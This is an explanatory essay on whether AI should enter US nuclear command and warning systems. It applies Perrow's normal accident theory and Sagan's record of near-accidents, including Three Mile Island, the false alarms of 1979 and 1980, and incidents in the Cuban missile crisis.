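# Interactive complexity and tight coupling from AI in nuclear command systems

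## How does a nuclear warning and command chain work, and where is AI entering it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and facilities through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US system includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of this equipment is based on Cold War designs, and the Department of Defense is now replacing many parts of it. AI is advancing rapidly at the same time, so planners have to decide which parts of the chain, if any, should use it.

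The worry behind that choice dates back at least to the 1980s, when the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents that no designer or operator can rule out. Their parts can affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step quickly forces the next, with little spare time and few substitutes or buffers. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested Perrow's claim on US nuclear operations. A rival school, high-reliability theory, holds that some organizations run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. AI could increase or reduce both interactive complexity and tight coupling in a warning system, depending largely on which step it is used in.

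### From sensor to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the US chain through an imagined Russian first strike. Two demands shape every step of the chain. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, which officials call positive control, and they must never work otherwise, which officials call negative control. These demands conflict because every extra code or second signature that makes an unauthorized launch harder can also fail or cause a delay when the order is genuine.

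The chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket motors. Hays expects one constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System, to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. Ground radars then track the missiles in flight. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the short polar routes from Russia, and there are others in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States shut down its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Other detectors, most of them aboard GPS satellites, register nuclear explosions anywhere in the world.

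Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a missile warning with two types of sensor that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and ground radar. Satellites detect heat and can mistake reflected sunlight for a rocket plume, but sunlight doesn't produce the radio echo that radar picks up from a solid object. Radar can be confused by space debris, for instance, but drifting debris has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. If both sensors report missiles on matching paths, any innocent explanation has to account for both measurements. This protection against false alarms depends on the two sensors going wrong for different reasons.

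Checking a satellite warning against radar also adds delay, because a radar can confirm a launch only after the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon. Some steps may come before that confirmation. Hays thinks that indications from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

Next, human operators interpret the readings and assess the threat. Present warning systems are semi-automated, so software handles the earlier step of detecting and tracking a possible launch (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The assessment then moves through a series of secure conferences. In the early ones, participants examine the warning data. If the evidence of a launch strengthens, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and review the options, then a final conference to oversee the sending of any order. The conferences link the president,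 the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Participants follow a script so that nobody skips a verification or misrecords a decision. For an intercontinental attack, the whole sequence may have to fit into 15 to 30 minutes.

Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, called the "football", that holds war plans and secure communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". He can choose a strike option that planners prepared years before or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. He might order a launch after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive (launch on warning), after the first detonations,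 or after the attack is over. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose.

The command center and Strategic Command turn a presidential decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. They transmit it over several paths at once, including satellite links and very low frequency radio from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. These frequencies penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive the order without surfacing. If an attack has destroyed the ground centers, classified rules allow a senior officer aboard an airborne command post to direct the order's execution, and the crew can send launch commands to land-based missiles.

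The crews who receive the message check that it is real using sealed authenticators, which hold time-sensitive codes that the military distributes in advance. Two operators must confirm and act independently, and the procedures divide knowledge so that no one person can complete a critical step alone. Most US weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents arming until it receives the right code. Hays stresses that its designers meant it to slow the process and leave room for a last human check. Accident theorists would call this slack, meaning spare time, resources or alternative routes that let people stop or correct a process before it causes harm. Land-based missiles have no such slack after launch because no one can disable them in flight, whereas a commander can still recall bombers.

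### Which kinds of software count as AI

Computers have done part of the work of missile warning from the start. First-generation warning radars relied on automated signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s US warning satellites recognized infrared signatures automatically. On this basis, Mishra and Reiner say in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, and they call only the newer models "novel".

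The narrower term "learned component" means software whose behavior engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. A written rule might classify a heat source as a missile if it is above a certain brightness and moves in a certain way, and an inspector can read that rule and dispute it. To build a learned component, engineers collect many examples of missiles and of other things, and an algorithm adjusts a large number of internal settings until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting criterion, so engineers find out how the component will behave mainly by testing it on further examples. They have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to use in these tests.

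Learned components vary widely in what they can do. A narrow classifier takes one fixed kind of input, such as the track of an object in flight, and returns a label or a score, such as a 93 percent likelihood of a missile. A data-fusion model combines readings from several sources into one estimate, such as a single track with a position, a speed and a level of confidence. Older fusion programs do this with equations that engineers wrote by hand. Fusion is especially important in a warning system because it merges channels that dual phenomenology keeps separate.

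A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, has a wider range of possible behavior than a classifier because it accepts almost any text and produces almost any text in reply. A staff officer could use one to summarize intelligence reports or draft options, but no test could cover every answer it might give. An agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems along the way, such as by querying databases, running programs or sending messages. An agent may act on its own mistake before anyone notices it, whereas somebody may still catch a classifier's wrong label.

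The Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)*, a primer for a workshop on AI, covers three subsystems where AI might be used: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Hays ranks possible uses by what a failure could lead to. He puts equipment monitoring, predictive maintenance and training simulators at the low end. He rates software that sorts information for commanders, or reroutes messages between them, as medium risk because it could bias a decision or cut a key person out of it. He rates automated threat assessment as high risk when opaque models drive a launch-on-warning decision. The ranking is his own judgment and isn't based on failure data, but it usefully treats "AI in nuclear command" as many separate proposals.

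### What is publicly known about adoption

Much of the evidence is secret, and even the directives for certifying NC3 systems are classified. But from the public record we can roughly distinguish AI already inside NC3, AI in the systems that supply NC3 with information, and AI that is only planned.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Department of Defense to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that progress on nuclear uses had not stopped, and gave the cybersecurity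 of NC3 as an example.

Taken literally, these statements do not quite agree, because software that protects NC3 networks is already inside NC3. Shanahan's sentence is also in tension with what General Anthony Cotton, the commander of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Cotton said that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making, and he spoke of opportunities to move toward adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. In October 2024, he had said that the command was "exploring all possible technologies" for modernizing NC3 (TechSpot, 2024). This evidence is still consistent with Hays's narrower and more careful claim that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

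In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, who draws on press coverage from that year, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. This is a narrow classifier for warning, the first step of the chain. If NC3 includes the warning sensors, as it usually does, a fielded version would be a learned component inside NC3. It might well make the system safer by leaving operators fewer false tracks to assess in a crisis, although a filter that discards false tracks can also discard a true one. Agahi describes the benefit as conditional on the software's success. Hays mentions that the Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with AI-based algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

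AI adoption is much further along in the systems around NC3 than in NC3 itself. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has used computer vision to find objects in surveillance imagery. Federal agencies are testing language models, and Scharre and Depp report that the US military has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. None of these is a nuclear system, but their outputs can affect what a president hears about an adversary's intentions. Shanahan regards this indirect integration as "all but certain".

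The boundary is also hard to enforce in practice. The older infrared satellites have passed nuclear certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended within the command chain. The Space Force and other agencies are now adding many smaller tracking satellites to the same mission, and Hays warns that deployment is moving faster than agreement on how to certify such networks. He asks, but does not settle, how officials should weigh lower-quality data from uncertified satellites against a certified warning, and what happens to nuclear surety when learned software combines the two.

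Some plans point toward closer integration. According to Hays, the design of Evolved Strategic Satcom, the satellite system that is to take over nuclear communications by the 2030s, allows for AI to be added later. The most detailed public plan for AI in missile tracking is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit with a deadline of September 24, 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must display data within 5 seconds of its arrival, and the objective is 2 seconds. Bidders must supply both a visual display for human operators and machine-to-machine interfaces that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

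The unit wants the alerts to carry confidence scores and to support three workflows. With an analyst in the loop, a person must act before the alert leads to any further step. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. An automated workflow doesn't require anyone to act or watch. Because one product has to support all three, each user can decide later how much human checking to require, and can change that decision without new software. The unit also asks for safeguards, including transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from.

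*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the engine in missile defense, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The Defense Innovation Unit does not describe it as a component of nuclear command, so citing the project as proof of AI in NC3 would be a mistake. A fast machine answer makes sense in missile defense because losing an interceptor to a false target is tolerable. But Hays notes that the upgraded early warning radars serve both missile defense and nuclear warning, so a tool built for the tempo of missile defense could end up informing nuclear warning.

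### Laws and declarations on human control

The US position dates to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former official who proposed such a pledge in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that defense officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got through almost because they had larger problems to deal with. He also says the restriction applies to the decision to use the weapons, and he objects to the common summary that the policy means no AI in NC3. He thinks AI belongs throughout NC3, including in early warning. Cotton repeated the 2022 commitment in his 2025 testimony.

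How much the sentence restricts depends on how broadly "informing" is read. A broad reading covers warning and assessment, including the sensors. But an officer who looks at a display of fused sensor data and passes on its conclusion also counts as a human in the loop, and the policy doesn't say how much that officer has to check.

Congress added its own statement in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. As Hays quotes it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section applies this to the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. The passage states a policy but does not prohibit any particular system, and it covers false or misleading warnings only insofar as they count as a failure of safeguards.

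There are fewer commitments between states. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls this a nonbinding agreement. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk that the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he would not call an agreement. He also considers it simpler and less expansive than the American pledge of 2022. The statement concerns the launch decision, while the AI in development concerns the information that comes before it.

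The widest declaration, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is also the one the nuclear powers like least. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that states maintain human control and oversight until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations record of the vote lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, observes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained. The resolution does not bind members, and RSIS sees its value in providing a forum for further talks. The vote is poor evidence that the opponents want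 machines to control their weapons. Britain and France made pledges on human control in 2022, much like the American one. The resolution also opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, a position the nuclear powers had reasons to resist whatever they thought about AI.

Little is public about what Russia and China have built. Russia has a system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers designed so that a retaliatory order could still go out after an attack had killed the leadership. It is the best-known case of automation close to the launch order, but it predates modern machine learning and does not show that Russia uses learned components there. The public record on China consists mainly of the 2024 statement. Vaddi calls the way each country brings AI into its military a well-kept secret, so outsiders cannot check whether either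 government keeps its word. Shanahan adds that some other nuclear-armed states separate their nuclear and conventional networks even less clearly than the United States does.

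## Which systems does Perrow say will have accidents whatever their operators do?

Charles Perrow built his theory on the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The company that built the reactor blamed the operators. Perrow wrote a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that the operators had acted reasonably given what they knew, and that such an accident was bound to happen at some plant eventually. He set out the full theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999).

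Perrow expects normal accidents, or system accidents, in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In these accidents, several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. Complexity produces these interactions, and tight coupling leaves people too little time and too few alternatives to recover. Good design and training can make such accidents rarer but, in his view, can't rule them out. He stressed that "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", and he called system accidents uncommon, even rare.

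### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it is part of the expected sequence of operation, or if people can see and understand it even though nobody planned it. For example, a crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows at once what will happen next. Perrow calls an interaction complex if it meets neither condition.

One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, and several minutes passed before the crew could know the engine room was on fire.

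People usually discover a link like that only afterwards, so the theory needs signs that an observer can look for beforehand. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a detailed summary of the book for a university course, lists six:

- Equipment that serves unrelated steps stands close together, so a leak or fire in one can reach another.
- There are many common-mode connections, where one part serves several others and its failure disturbs all of them. A heat exchanger that cools one circuit by warming another upsets both when it fails.
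- There are unfamiliar or unintended feedback loops.
- Operators have many controls whose settings can affect each other.
- Information is indirect, so operators have to infer what they can't measure.
- Nobody fully understands some of the processes, which is common where a plant transforms materials instead of assembling parts.

Neither size nor sophistication makes a system complex in Perrow's sense. He counts the production of fighter planes as linear and universities as complex. Linear and complex systems differ only in degree, because most interactions in any system are linear. In Piccard's illustration, a system prone to these accidents might have 90 percent linear interactions instead of 99 percent.

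Safety equipment can make matters worse. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who observed that engineers usually tried to fix common-mode failures by adding components, and that the added complexity was a main source of such failures.

### Tight and loose coupling

In a tightly coupled system, the process can't be delayed. A chemical reaction, for example, continues whether or not anyone is attending to it. The steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must plan buffers and substitutes in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

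According to Perrow, the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two designs from other firms. A crew at a plant with either of those designs would therefore have had several times as long to work out what was wrong after the same loss of water.

The two properties can occur separately. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so their operators usually understand what is happening even though they have few options. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so staff often have time to deal with a surprise in one department. Both properties can also be reduced, as Perrow says air traffic control did through better organization and technology.

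### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow sorts damage into four levels. A part is a single item, such as a valve. A unit is a group of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as a cooling circuit, and the subsystems make up the system, in this example the whole plant. He calls damage an incident if it stays within a part or unit, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system.

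Perrow calls an accident a component-failure accident if its failures follow an anticipated sequence, and a system accident if several failures interact in an unanticipated way. The distinction does not depend on severity. At the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, a sheet of zirconium, added at a safety committee's insistence, tore loose, blocked the coolant and caused fuel to melt. Perrow still classed this as a component-failure accident.

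### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor had two main water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat away from the core. That heat turned the water in the secondary circuit to steam, which drove the turbine.

In Piccard's account, about a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purified the secondary water, and probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. The turbine shut down, and the secondary circuit stopped removing heat. Emergency pumps started as intended, but they had no effect because workers had left their valves shut after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have shown the valves were closed. The operators discovered the closed valves eight minutes later.

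Control rods then stopped the chain reaction, though the core went on producing heat from radioactive decay. Pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that it was closed, because the light registered only the command to the valve, not the valve's position. These first failures took place within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

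The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that cushions the primary circuit against shocks. That level was rising, which suggested plenty of water, but steam was forming in the core and coolant was escaping. A hot drain pipe behind the relief valve might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so readings from the pipe were no longer a reliable sign. So many alarms were sounding that the operators switched some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind.

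Meanwhile, other emergency pumps were forcing cold water into the primary circuit. Standard procedure was never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a shock could burst the pipes, so the operators cut the flow by about half. That would have been sensible in a sealed circuit, but with the valve open it left the core with too little coolant. The core overheated and was seriously damaged. Thirty-three hours into the accident, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

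According to the manufacturer's training department, operators had instructions not to reduce the flow during a loss of coolant, but the crew could apply them only if they knew they were losing coolant. Their training covered accidents the designers had anticipated, generally with one major cause, because the possible combinations of several failures are nearly limitless. Some of the manufacturer's experts shared the fear of filling the pressurizer. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had reduced the flow in a very similar accident, but their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and they found the faulty valve in time.

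The President's Commission took a harsher view, naming "inappropriate actions" by operators and supervisors as the major cause. It thought the crew should have recognized the loss of coolant. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the human errors on poor equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's summary: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

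Perrow's defense of the crew is most convincing for the first minutes and weaker for the hours that followed, when people disbelieved very high temperature readings from the core. One can also accept the defense but reject his pessimism, since a light showing the valve's true position would have been a simple improvement. The same article notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies these features of accidents but is more confident that engineering and organization can deal with them. Perrow replies that each remedy fits the last accident. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told plants to keep the emergency flow on. Within months the new instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer replaced it with one closer to the original.

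### Who should have authority in an emergency

That reversal illustrates a problem with any rule that headquarters writes in advance. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to depart from the manual, because the people on the spot may be the only ones who can diagnose what is happening. But tight coupling requires operators to follow central orders promptly and exactly, because an action in one place quickly affects other parts of the system and there is no time for debate. Perrow says that he and his colleagues recognized the need for both but "could not find a way to have both".

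Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe the dilemma as a trade-off in which decentralizing an organization loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralizing does the reverse. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, likewise treats centralized control as necessary for tightly coupled systems. High-reliability theorists think that a strong shared culture lets local staff use their judgment while pursuing common goals.

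Both needs are acute in nuclear command. A warning officer must be free to doubt an alarm that looks real on the screen. But once the president gives a valid order, missile crews must carry it out without deciding for themselves whether the warning behind it was sound. The US chain of command therefore allows most discretion before the order and very little after it. This compromise is reasonable, but it makes good early judgment even more important.

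### What Perrow wrote about false missile warnings

According to Perrow, missile warning staff had plenty of practice with false alarms. Weather, flocks of birds and space launches triggered the sensors. The programmer Dan Bricklin, in a summary of Perrow's book reproduced in *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), puts the number of false alarms at several a day. Duty officers at the command centers discussed each one by telephone, and every few days an alarm looked serious enough to bring in more senior officials. No alarm had yet reached the third level of conference, which would include the president.

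On November 9, 1979, screens in Colorado, the Pentagon and Honolulu showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack. The military put a thousand land-based missiles on low-level alert and sent up ten fighters. The false attack came from a training tape whose data had passed from an auxiliary computer into the live system. Officers suspected an error within two minutes and certified the alarm as false after six. For comparison, Bricklin estimates that preparing a counterstrike in a submarine-launched attack would take ten minutes.

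In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed in a multiplexer, a device that routed messages from the warning center to other command posts. The center constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The faulty chip changed the zeros to twos and then to other numbers, and only some of the posts received the false numbers. The alarm recurred three days later. Officers established that it was false in less than three minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines. Perrow compared the fault to the valve light at Three Mile Island. Staff at the warning center knew what they had set the equipment to send, but no display showed them what it actually sent.

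Perrow was fairly calm about false alarms. He thought that with so many warnings the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well", and he said this was true in November 1979. In his account of the chip failure, officers knew the alarm was false because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles. This is a favorable judgment of how people handled false alarms, not an estimate of the chance of accidental war. It is slightly at odds with his chart of systems, which puts military early warning in the complex and tightly coupled quarter, along with nuclear plants and space missions.

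### Where the warning chain belongs on the two axes

Going through Perrow's signs one at a time, we find that the chain before modern AI looks less uniform than its place on the chart suggests. Some signs of complexity are clearly present. Nobody observes an attack directly, so officers infer one from heat and radar echoes. The multiplexer was a common-mode connection because one chip corrupted the displays at several posts. The training tape reached live screens by an unintended route. A feedback loop through the adversary was also possible, since Soviet forces might detect American alert measures and raise their own readiness, which American sensors would then pick up.

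But the main sequence ran in one direction, from sensors to assessment to decision. Dual phenomenology also kept the satellites and radars largely independent, so on balance the sensing end was fairly linear. Most of the complexity was in the computers and communications that carried the data to everyone's screens.

It is harder to judge how tightly coupled the system is, because that depends on policy. Officers have very little time to respond, especially to missiles from a nearby submarine. The conferences follow a fixed script, and nobody can improvise a replacement for a lost radar in time. But no step automatically forced a launch. Officers could end the process at any conference, and commanders could reverse the measures they took in 1979 and 1980.

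Under launch on warning, the system is about as tightly coupled as Perrow's reactors. A government that intends to retaliate only after nuclear detonations can discover a false alarm even when every sensor is wrong, because no warheads arrive. Perrow's placement is therefore more convincing for a country that plans to launch on warning than for one that plans to wait.

### Can anyone measure complexity, or say how soon an accident will come?

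One of the main complaints about the theory is that the answer depends so much on judgment. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He added that attempts to improve it with ideas about interest groups and power replace the theory instead of extending it. Scott Sagan used such ideas when he extended Perrow's argument to US nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety*. Hopkins still considered the theory problematic in his later paper *Issues in safety science*.

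Perrow's own figures support the criticism that his theory covers few accidents. As Piccard reports them, US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that 10 percent of these were accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1 percent of the reports. A defender of the theory can accept this and answer that system accidents may still include some of the worst disasters.

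The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In his 1981 article Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as synonyms, and only later separated them. His definition of an accident requires damage to people or objects, so it is unclear whether the 1980 false alarm counts as one. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because after a disaster investigators can nearly always find an interaction that nobody expected and conclude that the system was complex. Perrow himself observed that when no disaster follows, one can always say that "it was just luck".

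Calling an accident "inevitable" also leaves its rate unspecified. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of a catastrophic accident every year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 gives about a 40 percent chance of an accident, while 1 in 10,000 gives about half a percent. Perrow's claim is true in both cases, but a government would want to treat them very differently. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who concluded that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" because some systems will be retired long before an accident would be expected.

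The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. Leveson, in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), notes that no false alarm in 50 years of nuclear command led to a loss, and mainly credits very conservative engineering. Pavel Podvig (2025), writing on Soviet and Russian forces, thinks that such a complex enterprise was bound to produce accidents or false alarms. Both can be right. On the same simple assumptions, a system with a 6 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 50 years without one, so the clean record rules out very high risks but not lower risks that most people would still find intolerable.

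In 1981 Perrow predicted another sixteen or so serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the next five years, after at least sixteen up to then. He seems to have extrapolated this number from past experience rather than derived it from complexity and coupling. He later told IEEE Spectrum, in *A Career That's No Accident*, that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought.

Perrow's defenders can fairly reply that he claimed to describe a property of systems, not how often accidents happen, and that a low or unknown rate is little comfort when one accident could kill millions. The second point is why Perrow, in proposing to abandon nuclear weapons, weighs the possible catastrophe against the disadvantages of doing without them. Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability theorist, has credited the analysis of normal accidents with helping to counter decision-makers' unrealistic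 assumptions about the systems they direct.

The two variables are also easier to apply to a change in one system than to a comparison between industries. Engineers can count how many command posts depend on a single multiplexer and measure how many minutes are left after officers have checked an alarm. They can see that a new design has made either number worse without knowing whether a warning center is more complex than a chemical plant.

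## What did Scott Sagan find in the record of US nuclear operations?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the high-reliability view by looking for near-accidents in the record of US nuclear operations. The absence of accidental nuclear wars couldn't settle the question because it fits both views equally well. If good organizations can control such hazards, the record should show few dangerous incidents, safeguards that stopped them as planned, and corrections afterwards. Perrow's theory predicts many incidents, some caused by safety measures, and repeated mistakes.

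Much of the evidence had been secret. Toton and Scouras (2019) list Sagan's sources as public material, documents he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and eyewitness accounts. Their paper, *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, relies largely on Sagan's book for its account of the Cuban missile crisis.

The US nuclear force should also have been a favorable case for the optimists. In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), Sagan calls the United States a tough test of his approach because it has a highly professional military under strong civilian control. Craig adds in *Testing Organisation Man* (2012) that avoiding an accident was a top political priority, that leaders would suffer along with everyone else if one happened, and that the crews were isolated, disciplined and intensively trained. If safety measures failed in these conditions, they would probably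 fail in poorer or less stable countries too.

*High reliability organizations* lists the measures that the optimists rely on. Sagan set a pessimistic prediction against each of them.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders put safety first and pay for it | Safety competes with output, budgets and careers |
| Redundancy | Several independent channels make the whole system reliable | Backups add complexity, hide faults and can fail from one shared cause |
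| Decentralization and culture | Shared values let the people closest to a danger act quickly and well | Tight coupling calls for central control, and strong loyalty encourages disdain for critics and even cover-ups |
| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents, near-misses and simulations | Blame and self-interest discourage honest reports, so errors recur |

An incident that somebody caught in time can fit either theory. Judging which one it supports requires knowing how the incident began, what stopped it, and whether anyone changed the procedure afterwards.

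### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. When President Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22, US forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, increased its flights of nuclear-armed B-52 bombers from 12 a day to 66.

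Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally test-fired missiles across the Pacific. Under the alert, crews there began fitting nuclear warheads to nine of the ten test missiles. The tenth, an Atlas, was already scheduled for a test flight, so it kept its dummy warhead. Nobody managing the alert thought to cancel the test, and those running it needed no new permission from Washington. At 4:00 a.m. on October 26, they launched the Atlas toward Kwajalein Atoll. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the president did not know about the launch.

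Each decision made sense to the people who took it. The danger was that a Soviet agent who had noticed the warheads going onto the missiles might take the launch for the start of an attack. It is hard to say how serious this danger was. Toton and Scouras call the launch a high-risk event but concede that nobody knows whether the Soviets saw it. Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time, as Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) points out, so somebody near the base would have had to report the launch. A single missile heading for the mid-Pacific would also have been an unlikely way to start a war.

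The next day a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft flew north from Alaska to collect radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests. These flights had been routine since the late 1950s and, Craig says, no one had thought to cancel them. The pilot lost his way and crossed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American commanders sent fighters from Alaska to protect him on the way home. Because of the alert, ground crews had already armed these fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles. The single pilot in each could physically fire the missiles without a code from anyone else.

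A navigation error had put Soviet fighters and nuclear-armed American fighters in the air at the same time, on the most dangerous day of the crisis. The scientists who planned the sampling flights, the officers who chose the fighters' weapons and the commanders who sent help had not planned for this combination. The U-2 got home, and according to Craig, the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment, though accounts differ on whether they could have climbed high enough to hit the plane.

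At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* reports that the missile wing accepted them before Boeing's technicians had finished their tests, and that no one was entirely sure they would work. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, ordered the wing's commander to find a way to launch them. The commander's airmen had to "kluge the system", and they brought the first missile to alert at 3:07 p.m. on October 27. The next day, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered the Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

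Sagan's account of the same improvisation, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, is darker. Launching a Minuteman was supposed to require the agreement of separate control centers, so that no crew could fire alone. He writes that officers rigged the missiles so they could launch them immediately and independently, a serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, he writes, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Neither account suggests that anyone meant to launch without orders. But if the pressure came from Power, as the base's own history indicates, the choice of readiness over safety began at the top of the command rather than with junior officers.

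The false warning came on October 28. To watch for launches from Cuba, the military had hurriedly reassigned several radars that normally tracked objects in space. Operators of one at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the North American air defense command, that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a tape simulating a missile from Cuba had been playing just as a real satellite appeared on the instruments.

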